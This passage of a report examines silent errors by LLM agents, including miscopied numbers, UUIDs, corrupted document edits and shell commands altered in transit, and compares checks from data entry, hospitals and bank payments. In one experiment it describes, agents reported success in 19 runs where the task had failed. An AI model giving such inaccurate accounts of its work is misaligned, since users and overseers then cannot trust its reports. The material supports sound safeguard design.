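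Smaller models copy less reliably, even on random text. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99.2% of random sequences exactly, while two small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, copied 81.2% and 78.4%. All three did much worse on text from contracts, which DeepSeek V4 Pro copied exactly only 56% of the time.

### Reporting a single number

A model can also get a number wrong when it has only one to report. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about crime in Chicago. The model, gpt-oss-120b, turns each question into a database query and, after the query runs, writes the answer in plain English. In 849 cases the result was a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399 of the answers (47%) repeated the number exactly. In one case the database returned 2,158,897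 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806.

The 47% is an average of two very different periods. Exact answers rose from 110 of 560 (20%) in the earlier runs to all 289 in the later ones. The change came between the second and third of five runs with the same settings and agent code. Rao and colleagues suggest that the hosting company may have changed how it ran the model, but they could not verify this.

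The errors therefore probably came more from how gpt-oss-120b was running than from any fixed limit of the model. It copied 28-digit numbers without a mistake in the short lists of Haque and colleagues. The 47% is not a useful estimate for frontier models. But the sudden change matters for any agent that uses a hosted model, because the agent's error rate can apparently shift a great deal without its owner changing anything. A test before launch would not reveal a later increase. Rao and colleagues propose that a program check whether every number in the answer appears in the query result, which would catch errors like the one above however often they occur.

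### Account numbers and UUIDs

No controlled study seems to have measured how often current frontier models miscopy account numbers or UUIDs. The direct evidence comes from companies that ran into the problem.

Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) describes models that occasionally swapped two characters in a UUID, confused two UUIDs or invented one. These errors became more frequent as the number of UUIDs in the prompt grew, but Dexter gives no rates. In a small test by the software company Boundary, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to group 200 items into 100 classes and list each class once. It made 29 and 68 errors in two runs with UUIDs as class identifiers, and 7 and 5 in two runs with whole numbers. These counts include classes that the model left out or counted incorrectly, not just copying errors, and two runs with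 each type of identifier are too few for a reliable rate.

Both companies recommend replacing UUIDs with short numbers before the model sees them and converting them back afterwards. This reduces errors but makes the remaining ones harder to detect. A database rejects nearly every miscopied UUID, but if the classes are numbered from 1 to 100, almost any wrong number belongs to another class. Adding a check character to each short number would restore much of this protection.

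*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking tasks, offers some indirect evidence. It counts the tool calls that visibly failed. Calls to a tool for company filings, which requires a series of identifiers, failed 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for file operations. Some of these failures may have had causes other than wrong identifiers, and the agents recovered from most failed calls. The count leaves out wrong identifiers that the tool accepted.

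### Editing documents

When an agent edits a document, it often has to reproduce most of the text and change only part of it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the resulting damage by testing 19 models on a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark covers 52 professional fields, with documents such as accounting ledgers, crystal structures and sheet music.

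Laban and colleagues used edits that can be undone, so they didn't need a correct answer for every edit, as researchers normally would. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original. The main test chained ten such pairs, for a total of 20 edits.

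A separate program for each field then compared the final document with the original. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing the amount to 800 g lowers it considerably.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
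| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

On average, the three best models lost 25%, and the full set of 19 lost about half. These percentages are losses on a similarity score that weights some parts of a document more than others, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least 10 points. The models reproduced the document almost perfectly in many rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's test sequences and 55% of GPT-5.4's contained at least one such drop. A user who finds the first few edits perfect therefore can't safely assume that later ones will be too.

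Python code held up best, with 17 of the 19 models keeping a score of at least 98%, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did relatively well on highly structured documents, such as chess games and files describing molecules, but worse on recipes, fiction, earnings statements and music notation. Tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, caused more damage than local changes.

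Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the frontier models mostly altered it. This makes the frontier models' errors harder to catch. A program can detect a missing ledger entry by counting the entries, but the count stays the same if an amount changes.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did slightly worse than without it, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often wrote out whole files by hand when they could have edited them with code. A better harness might have helped.

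Newer models probably do better than these, which date from early 2026 or before. The table shows how much OpenAI's models improved in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Tasks such as marking one order as refunded are also easier than most of the benchmark's edits. But real documents are often longer. GPT-5.4 kept 91% after 20 edits when the document had about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 60% when it had 10,000.

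### Calls altered on the way

Software can also damage a tool call after the model has written it correctly. Yang and colleagues' figure of 12.0% for Claude Code on Windows comes from a sample of 47,828 shell commands. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran these commands over 11 weeks for six developers at one company.

Rerunning old commands could have deleted files or changed data, so Yang and colleagues sent each command along the same path but replaced the program at the end with one that only reported what it received. A program can interpret two different texts the same way, so they used the original program's rules to decide whether the meaning had changed.

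The 12.0% refers to 902 of 7,491 commands that contained an embedded block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. Most commands have none of these features. About 2.5% of all the commands in the sample changed.

In Claude Code, the changes came from Git Bash, a program that runs Linux-style commands on Windows. It merged pairs of backslashes into single ones and cut off commands after about 8,000 characters. The merged backslashes were more dangerous because 535 of the 663 commands they damaged ran without any reported error. All 11 commands cut short before the researchers installed a repair failed with an error. Codex used PowerShell, another Windows program, which removed quotation marks or split one value into several.

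The rate varies widely between users. For two developers outside the company, 7 of 657 comparable commands on Windows (about 1%) changed, all silently. On Linux, none of the 161,214 Codex commands from outside developers changed.

When a damaged command produces an error message, the model appears to have written the command badly. In the company's sample, 426 commands failed because Bash or Python could not parse them. In 306 of these, the model had written a valid command and the path had damaged it. Neither the error message nor the transcript showed the damage, so the language model used to judge such failures nearly always attributed them to the agent's model.

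The agent receives the same misleading message and may rewrite a command that was already correct. In one experiment, 13 models had to save a code change with a note containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the note arrived intact in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although the task had failed.

Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen2.5 models each command both as sent and as received, but the models did not complete significantly more tasks. Changing how the harness passed commands worked much better. When it passed them in a form that the faulty step did not interpret, such as a file, 137 of 173 previously failed test tasks succeeded without any change to what the model had written. In Claude Code, this fix added about four milliseconds per command.

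Qwen2.5 is an old model family, and current models might make better use of the information. But the same Windows set-up will damage the same command in the same way, whichever model writes it.

### What a checksum or a lookup would catch

A program can catch a wrong value only if it has something to compare it with. If the value should stay the same, the program can compare it with a checksum or an earlier copy. If the correct value is stored somewhere, the program can look it up. If the agent has to work out the value itself, the program may have nothing to compare it with.

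| Error | Caught by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes backslashes from a command | Checksum | The harness computes it before sending, and the receiving program verifies it |
| The model omits or alters numbers in a long list | Checksum | Code compares the copied list with the original |
| The model miscopies an account number | Check digit | Most such errors make the number invalid |
| An edit changes lines it should have left alone | Checksum | Code compares those lines before and after |
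| The model miscopies a UUID | Lookup | The database has no such record |
| The answer misstates a query result | Lookup | Code searches the result for the number in the answer |
| The agent refunds the other Maria Lopez | Lookup | Code compares the email address on the order with the sender's |
| The model misunderstands the question and queries the wrong thing | Neither | The query is valid and the result is real |
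| The model puts an expense in the wrong category | Neither | The entry was supposed to change, and no correct version exists yet |

A lookup has to return enough information for an agent to tell the records apart. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a complete lookup prevented nearly all silent changes to the account of another customer with the same name.

Checking only a value's format is a much weaker safeguard. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserted one wrong but correctly formatted value into an agent's first tool call. In runs where every call passed the format check, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

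The Chicago crime agent also made errors that neither method addresses. One version tested each query before running it and let the model correct any that failed, which repaired all 160 failed queries. But in every configuration, about four to six of the 96 questions still produced a query that ran normally and returned the wrong result. For example, when asked about districts with no homicides, the agent found 23, but the correct answer was 4.

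Checking invariants, relations that must hold whenever the work is correct, can catch some of these errors. For example, when an agent splits a ledger by type of expense, the totals of the new files must add up to the original total. Checking this would expose a lost or altered amount, but not a train ticket filed under office supplies, because the total would still be right.

No study seems to have taken a representative set of real agent errors and counted how many fall into each group. Without such a count, the proportion of agents' silent errors that checksums and lookups would prevent is unknown.

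## Experiments on human data entry: double entry against checking by eye

Double entry and visual checking were two common ways to catch the silent errors clerks made when copying figures from paper forms into databases. In double entry, someone types every form a second time, and a program lists the fields where the two versions differ. In visual checking, a person compares the typed figures with the form by eye. Double entry relies on redundancy and visual checking on vigilance, so experiments comparing them are the closest human parallel to the choice agent designers face.

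### How many errors each method catches

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry, in which they typed the data only once. After training, each student entered 30 sheets containing six types of data. The visual checkers left 2,958% more errors than the double-entry group, about 30 times as many. They did not do significantly better than the single-entry group.

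These errors affected the statistics calculated from the data. For example, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions in a test agree with each other. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) typed in 20 sheets with deliberate mistakes and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the mistakes by double entry, visual checking, reading aloud with a partner or reading aloud alone. Double entry was again by far the most accurate. Reading aloud alone was faster but less accurate, and it did better than visual checking for only one type of data.

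Students are not professional clerks, and planted errors may differ from natural ones. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, studied natural errors at the Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed 560 forms with 104,720 fields and made 358 errors, a rate of 0.34%. The registry then tried double entry and reading aloud, in which one operator reads out the typed data while another follows along on the form.

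| Method | Errors caught by a different operator | Errors caught by the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

Double entry took 74.8 hours in total and reading aloud took 57.9. With a different operator, double entry would miss about 42 of the 358 errors and reading aloud about 145, or 3.5 times as many. That gap is much smaller than the factor of 30 among the students, who checked silently. The size of the advantage varies with the people, the data and the way they check, but double entry was the most accurate method in all three experiments.

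### Why double entry works, and when it fails

Double entry works because two people rarely make the same mistake in the same field. Suppose each person gets one field in 300 wrong. If their errors are independent, both get the same field wrong once in 90,000 fields on average, and the program that compares their entries still reports a difference unless both typed the same wrong value. If one in ten of these double errors match, one field in 900,000 ends up wrong without a warning.

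In the registry, double entry missed about 42 errors, far more than this calculation suggests. At an error rate of 0.34%, two independent operators would both be wrong in only about one of the 104,720 fields. The operators' errors probably had common causes. If a handwritten 1 looks like a 7, both operators may type 7. An operator who types the same form twice also has the same habits both times, which would explain why the detection rate was lower when one operator did both entries.

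A model that writes an order number a second time from the same transcript is more like the same operator keying it twice than a different operator keying it. But an agent's designer can often do better by having a program compare the agent's copy directly with the original. Clerks needed a second keying because the computer could not read the paper, whereas Maria's order number is already in the harness as text, so the comparison takes almost no computation.

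Finding a mismatch doesn't settle which version is right. Whenever the double-entry students in the 2019 experiment left errors behind, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by introducing a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest directing attention back to the original sheet, perhaps by having a new person resolve the mismatches. An agent makes the same mistake if it recalculates a rejected check digit to fit the number instead of checking the number against its source.

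### Error rates in clinical research

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. After removing outliers, they calculated a pooled rate for each of four methods. One of these, medical record abstraction, involves reading a patient's records and picking out the values a study needs.

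| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range, in errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% | 70–2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% | 2–358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% | 4–650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% | 4–33 |

Double entry had about half the error rate of single entry, a smaller gain than in the experiments. The difference was larger between the worst databases, which had 650 errors per 10,000 fields with single entry and 33 with double entry. Double entry may therefore help most where the first typing is poor.

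These are weak data for comparing methods. Nearly all the papers reported a single error rate without a comparison group, and how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Teams with high error rates were also probably less likely to publish them.

Abstraction produced more than 20 times as many errors as single entry, a gap too large to be explained by differences in how errors were counted. Double entry of the finished form catches none of the abstraction errors, because both typists copy the same wrong value. These are immune errors in Verhoeff's sense. If agents are similar, they are much more likely to choose the wrong value from a long record than to miscopy the right one. Hospitals use a second identifier to guard against one such error, choosing the wrong patient.

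### What range checks add

A range check rejects or flags values outside set limits, such as an adult height of 17 cm. Many clinical databases run such checks on screen while the clerk types. Garza and colleagues found that forms of single entry varied greatly, and they expect on-screen checks to reduce errors. They also think these checks probably work better than visual verification of scanned forms, since human inspectors in other fields had error rates of 16.4 to 30.0%. But they caution that teams that install checks may be more careful in general, so the checks may not be the cause of a lower error rate.

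Range checks miss any wrong value that falls within the limits, such as a 4 typed when the patient ticked the third of five boxes. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, compared entry methods on 398 questionnaires from hip-replacement patients, using an entry program with range checks. Single entry still left 8 errors in 21,608 check-box fields, while double entry left 1.

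An automatic scanner also left only one error in the check-box fields. When it could not interpret an answer, it stopped and waited for a person to decide. This happened for about 20% of the handwritten numbers, but for no more than 2.2% of the answers on any check-box questionnaire. The scanner's accuracy therefore depended partly on leaving unclear answers to a person.

### The case against double entry

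Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008), in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, concluded that such control isn't worth its cost. One data manager typed in 6,446 charts from a Greek survey on cancer screening, in four phases. After each phase, other staff checked the data, and a colleague went through the mistakes with the data manager before the next phase began. Despite its name, this control was not double entry.

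The feedback did not help. The risk of a mistake was 1.28 times as high in the last phase as in the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because there was only one data manager, the result may not apply to others. It is evidence against trying to make a person more careful, but not against double entry. However, Mauri and colleagues cite an earlier clinical trial in which double entry did not significantly reduce errors.

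They recommend electronic range checks instead. Staff checked flagged values and a random sample of records against the paper charts. For age, 11 of 416 flagged values were wrong, compared with 1 of 800 chosen at random. For number of children, 12 of 223 flagged values were wrong, compared with 9 of 800. The filter for age at marriage did no better than random selection, with 5 errors in 336 flagged values and 15 in 424 chosen at random.

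Range checks can direct people to likely errors, but they can also produce many false alarms. The height filter flagged 827 values, of which only 38 were wrong, so staff looked up more than 20 charts for each error they found. The comparison also doesn't show what share of all errors the filters caught, and they would miss an error such as a height of 172 cm entered as 182.

*The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines that combined double entry with range checks and other database rules. Two people entered each form for the children in the main trial. After a year, the errors were so minor that the organisers reconsidered the second entry. They found that error rates had taken six to seven months to settle and were still high on some forms, including those for serious adverse events, and they kept double entry.

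Another objection is that the errors may not matter. Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Two clerks at each site separately entered the worm-egg counts, and 201 of their 28,980 entries (0.69%) were wrong. Correcting them changed the share of infected children by at most about one percentage point, and the drug's official rating stayed the same for every worm in every country.

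One result, for whipworm in Laos, did change considerably. The drug reduced egg counts by 49.0% according to the second clerk's data, but the corrected figure was 40.5%. Vlaminck and colleagues note that a difference this large would matter in a trial of a new treatment, and they still recommend double entry because it takes little time.

Errors like these often have little effect on a study because it averages over hundreds of people. An agent's errors don't average out, because later correct refunds don't fix one that went to the wrong customer.

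### How the design of a keypad creates errors

The device people use to enter numbers also affects how many errors remain. In *Unreliable numbers*, Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015) compared eight designs for entering numbers on devices such as calculators and drug pumps. Their earlier laboratory work suggests that people enter about 3.5% of numbers wrongly without noticing.

Testing all eight designs on people would have taken too long, so the researchers used a computer simulation. For each design, a simulated operator entered 100 million numbers and sometimes repeated, omitted, swapped or mistyped keys. The researchers varied how often the operator noticed a slip and tried to correct it.

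Two common commercial designs left wrong numbers even when the operator tried to correct every slip. Suppose a nurse wants to enter 2.5 but presses the decimal point twice. One of the two designs ignores the second press, so when the nurse presses delete to remove the extra point, it removes the only one. The nurse then types 5, which makes the number 25, ten times the intended dose. The iPhone calculator of the time had this fault.

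A design with no delete key, where the operator had to clear the number and start again, did better than the two faulty designs. The safest designs also checked for suspicious entries and made the operator deal with them. The exact error rates depend on assumptions about how people type, but the delete key is faulty whatever those assumptions are.

Such a device may also record the wrong number as the nurse's entry, so an investigator blames the nurse. Similarly, the transcript made the model look responsible for the damaged commands that Yang and colleagues studied. More care by the nurse or the model would not remove either fault.

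In eye-tracking experiments, Thimbleby and colleagues found that people looked at the keyboard more than the display, so they could easily miss a brief warning. The researchers recommend keeping a warning on screen until the operator responds. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a gate that holds the refund until somebody resolves the problem, rather than a line of text in the tool result.

### Why people miss rare errors

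At the transplant registry, a person checking by eye would see about 292 correct fields for every wrong one. Psychologists have studied why people do badly at this kind of task, and only some of the reasons depend on human fatigue.

The classic experiment on fatigue is Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948 after wartime research on radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. The volunteers missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one, a decline in detection that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

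Data entry may show a similar decline. In the first phase of the Greek survey, the random checks found errors in 0.55% of entries near the start of the form and 3.64% near the end, about 110 fields later. Mauri and colleagues blame fatigue. But the early fields were age and weight, while the later ones were age at marriage and at first sexual intercourse, so the later answers may simply have been harder to read or enter.

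Models don't get tired. If the harness starts a new session for each check, the thousandth check begins under the same conditions as the first. But a model's performance can decline within one long session for other reasons. Haque and colleagues found worse copying in long lists, and Laban and colleagues found more damage in long documents. Giving the model only the value and its source might help, but a rest would not.

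A second cause is rarity. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

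This cause depends on expectations, so it could also apply to a model. A model may have learned in training that tool results are usually correct, and a long series of correct results in its input could strengthen that expectation. If so, a test in which half the tool results are wrong would overestimate how many errors the model detects in real use. Experiments with planted errors may also overestimate how many errors human checkers catch, for the same reason.

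People also check less carefully when a machine usually does the job well. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in 2010. In one experiment from 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to report a problem. The volunteers caught about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in both cases.

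Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people over-rely on automation mainly when several tasks compete for their attention, and that this affects experts as well as beginners. A model could over-rely on a tool for a similar reason, even without fatigue, because its instructions are to complete the refund, not to audit the order service. Giving the check to a separate model with no other task would resemble the condition in which the volunteers did well, although the second model might still rely too much on the tool.

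Over-reliance also makes it harder to combine the two safeguards. An employee who knows that a program verifies every order number may stop looking closely at the orders and miss the refund to the wrong Maria Lopez, whose order number is valid.

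## Field evidence from hospitals and payments

Hospitals and banks often deal with people who have the same name. A doctor can order the right drug for the wrong patient, and a customer can send the right amount to the wrong account. A check digit cannot catch either mistake if the wrong number belongs to a real patient or account. Both industries have therefore added second identifiers and forced checks, and researchers have measured the results in several working systems.

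### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs and tests on a computer, and they sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) found a way to count these errors in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*. Their program searches for cases in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers asked clinicians about 223 of these cases and found that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

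By this measure, clinicians in four hospitals placed an estimated 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, that is 58 in every 100,000 orders, and one clinician in six made the mistake. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders per hospital per year.

Most of the hospital studies rely on this measure, which captures near misses that clinicians corrected before they reached the patient (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). It leaves out wrong orders that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap. A check that reduces the noticed errors by a third probably reduces the others too, but not necessarily by the same amount. In principle, a check could even lower the count by making clinicians less likely to recheck their orders.

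### Confirming the identity or typing it again

In the second part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. The first group had to confirm the patient's name, sex and age with one click before ordering. The second had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen. The third ordered as usual.

Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2 to 28%). Typing the details reduced them by 40% (29 to 50%).

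The difference probably arises because a click gives the computer nothing to compare. A clinician who expects to see the right patient can click without reading, but typing "ML, female, 54" requires thinking about who the patient is, and the details won't match if the open record belongs to somebody else. This works only if the clinician enters the details from knowledge of the intended patient, because details copied from the open record will always match. Even with re-entry, about 60% of the errors remained.

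A forced pause may also reduce errors. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments where clinicians saw a confirmation message that they could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch). After two years, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before. This was not a randomised trial, but the initial drop remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

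Clinicians looked at the message for 4.2 seconds on average, which added about two minutes to a shift. But wrong-patient orders are rare, so the message interrupted many correct orders for each error it prevented. Green and colleagues estimated that preventing one error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or roughly 1,300 messages. A harness that compares two fields in code takes almost none of a person's time, unlike one that asks Maria to confirm every refund.

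Identity checks also miss errors that don't involve the wrong patient. In one year of data from a large health system, Spector and colleagues counted 11,537 orders that clinicians moved to a different patient within minutes. In 112,114 cases, clinicians cancelled an order and placed it again for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose or the frequency. Some of these clinicians may have changed their minds, but a second patient identifier would not catch any of the real errors.

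### Distinct names for newborns

A newborn needs a wristband immediately, often before the parents have chosen a name. Hospital software requires a first name, so many hospitals entered "Babygirl" or "Babyboy". AHRQ PSNet's *Use of Temporary Names for Newborns and Associated Risks* reports that more than 80% of US newborn intensive care units did this. A unit could therefore have a Babygirl Jackson, a Babygirl Johnson and a Babygirl Jones at the same time.

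One 50-bed unit in New York began to include the mother's first name in babies' temporary names, so that Babygirl Jackson became Wendysgirl Jackson. The researchers compared the year before the change with the year after. Each year included more than 1,000 babies, according to Montefiore Einstein (2015), the medical centre that ran the study. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, with a wide confidence interval of 3% to 58%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop could have had other causes.

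Distinct names also seem to help where clinicians already have to re-enter the patient's details. Over seven years and more than 850,000 orders in newborn intensive care, re-entry cut wrong-patient orders from 117.2 to 60.2 per 100,000. Adding distinct names reduced them further, to 45.6.

The new names work less well for twins, whose names might be 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl. The Hamming distance between these names is 1, so a single wrong character turns one sibling's name into the other's. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Wrong-Patient Orders among Multiple vs Singleton Births*, studied 10,819 babies in six units that used distinct names. Twins, triplets and larger sets had 66.0 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, compared with 41.7 for single babies. Mix-ups between siblings accounted for 29.9 of the 66.0. Without them, the rate was about the same as for single babies.

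The naming rule made babies from different families easier to tell apart, but siblings still had nearly identical names. An online shop could make the same mistake by adding the customer's name to each order number. This would help an agent tell Maria's order from another customer's, but not her kettle order from her toaster order.

### Photographs and limits on open records

A patient's photograph in the record gives the clinician a second identifier without an extra click. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed a photograph. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of such errors (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). Neither study assigned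 photographs at random, so patients with a photograph may have differed from the rest. For example, staff may photograph fewer emergency patients.

Patient photographs combine structural redundancy with vigilance. The designer adds redundant information, but no program checks the face, so the clinician still has to notice when the photograph shows the wrong patient.

In a 2013 study, many clinicians who had placed orders for the wrong patient blamed an interruption. They had switched to another record to deal with it, then forgotten to switch back. Limiting clinicians to one open record at a time seemed an obvious way to prevent such mix-ups, so US guidance from 2016 recommended it.

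A randomised trial in New York found that limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Between 2015 and 2017, half of 3,356 clinicians worked under this limit, and the other half could open up to four records. Across more than 12 million orders in about 4.5 million ordering sessions, the rate of wrong-patient orders was 90.7 per 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference well within chance. The trial also found no difference in the emergency, inpatient or outpatient departments.

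The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions. The limit on open records also had drawbacks. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The updated guidance drops the limit and strengthens the advice on photographs and barcodes.

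Unlike the more successful measures, the limit adds no information about the patient. A clinician with only one record open can still have the wrong one open, and nothing on the screen makes the mistake easier to notice.

### Barcodes at the bedside

A drug ordered for the right patient can still go to the wrong one. Many hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband and on each package of medicine. The nurse scans both, and the computer compares them with the patient's current orders. It raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong.

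*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) studied this system while a large teaching hospital was introducing it. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses and recorded the errors, including ones the nurses hadn't noticed. Not counting doses given early or late, errors fell from 11.5% of doses on units without barcodes to 6.8% on units with them. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

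The hospital also replaced its paper medication records with electronic ones, which received doctors' orders directly. Staff no longer had to copy orders by hand, which removed the opportunity for copying errors, and these fell from 6.1% to zero. Because the hospital made both changes, the study can't separate the effect of the scan from the effect of the new records. The hospital also did not choose units at random.

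Barcodes may help partly by making nurses more likely to check at all. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two surgical wards in a British hospital. Nurses checked the patient's identity in 74% of cases on the ward without barcodes and more often on the ward with them. Drug rounds took about the same time on both wards.

### A second nurse as the safeguard

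For high-risk medicines, hospitals often require a second nurse to check the first one's work. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a shared check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 mg for Maria, can you confirm?", and the second nurse is likely to agree.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 (1%) received an independent check, while 3,296 (93%) received a shared one. The researchers compared each dose with the patient's records and found no significant difference in errors between doses with a double check and doses with an incomplete check or none. Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes.

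When the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had about 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have their own reason to. But nurses who volunteer for a check may also be more careful in general.

A simulation gives a result more favourable to double checks. Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned emergency and intensive-care nurses to work with or without a double check and planted two errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a wrong vial. With a single check, 9% of nurses found the wrong dose and 54% found the wrong vial. With a double check, 33% found the wrong dose and 100% found the wrong vial. The experiment involved only 43 pairs of nurses, so these figures are imprecise, and nurses in a simulation may expect planted errors.

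Neither study settles whether independent checks find more errors than shared ones. The hospital study had too few independent checks to compare, and the simulation compared double checks with single ones. The data-entry experiments give some reason to expect independent checks to do better, since a different operator caught more errors than the one who had typed the data. But the Australian hospital study shows that requiring double checks doesn't guarantee independent ones. For an agent, the equivalent of a shared check is a second model reading the first one's reasoning and conclusion before giving its own.

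### Matching a name to an account number

When a bank transfer depends only on the account number, a valid but wrong number sends the money to a stranger, even if the payer typed the right name. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) describes Confirmation of Payee, introduced in Britain in 2020, as a service that checks a recipient's name against the account details when somebody sets up a payment.

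The payer enters a name and an account number. Before the payment goes out, the payer's bank sends both to the recipient's bank, which compares the name with the one on the account. There is no central database of names. The payer then sees one of four results.

| Result | What the payer sees | What the payer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Continue |
| Close match, such as "Maria Lopes" for "Maria Lopez" | The actual name on the account | Correct the name, or continue |
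| No match | A warning, without the actual name | Check the details, cancel, or continue at greater risk |
| Check unavailable | A message that the bank could not check | Check another way, cancel, or continue |

Close matches between names are the hardest case to design for. People use nicknames and married names, and companies trade under names that differ from their legal ones. A strict rule flags many correct payments, but a loose one may accept a stranger with a similar name. Even an exact match does not distinguish between two people named Maria Lopez.

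Showing the account holder's actual name helps a payer who made a spelling mistake, but the payer can also copy that name into the form and get a perfect match without finding out whether the account belongs to the right person. An agent could do the same. To prevent this, the harness should compare the displayed name with the name on the original invoice.

The EU has a similar system called Verification of Payee. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer it free for instant and ordinary transfers in euros. As in Britain, the payer can go ahead despite a mismatch. Businesses that submit payments in batches can opt out of the check, which matters for automated systems because they may send payments this way.

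### What the payment figures show

Most of the official British figures measure how much people use the service. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that it runs more than 2 million checks a day and covers over 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant bank transfers. These figures don't show how many mistakes the checks prevented.

The best available figure is for claims, in which the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank to return money sent to the wrong account. In June 2025, the service's operator reported that claims as a percentage of payments had fallen by 53%. This suggests a substantial benefit, but it's weaker evidence than the hospital trials because there was no comparison group and the operator did not give the dates it compared or the underlying numbers. Claims also exclude mistakes that payers never notice.

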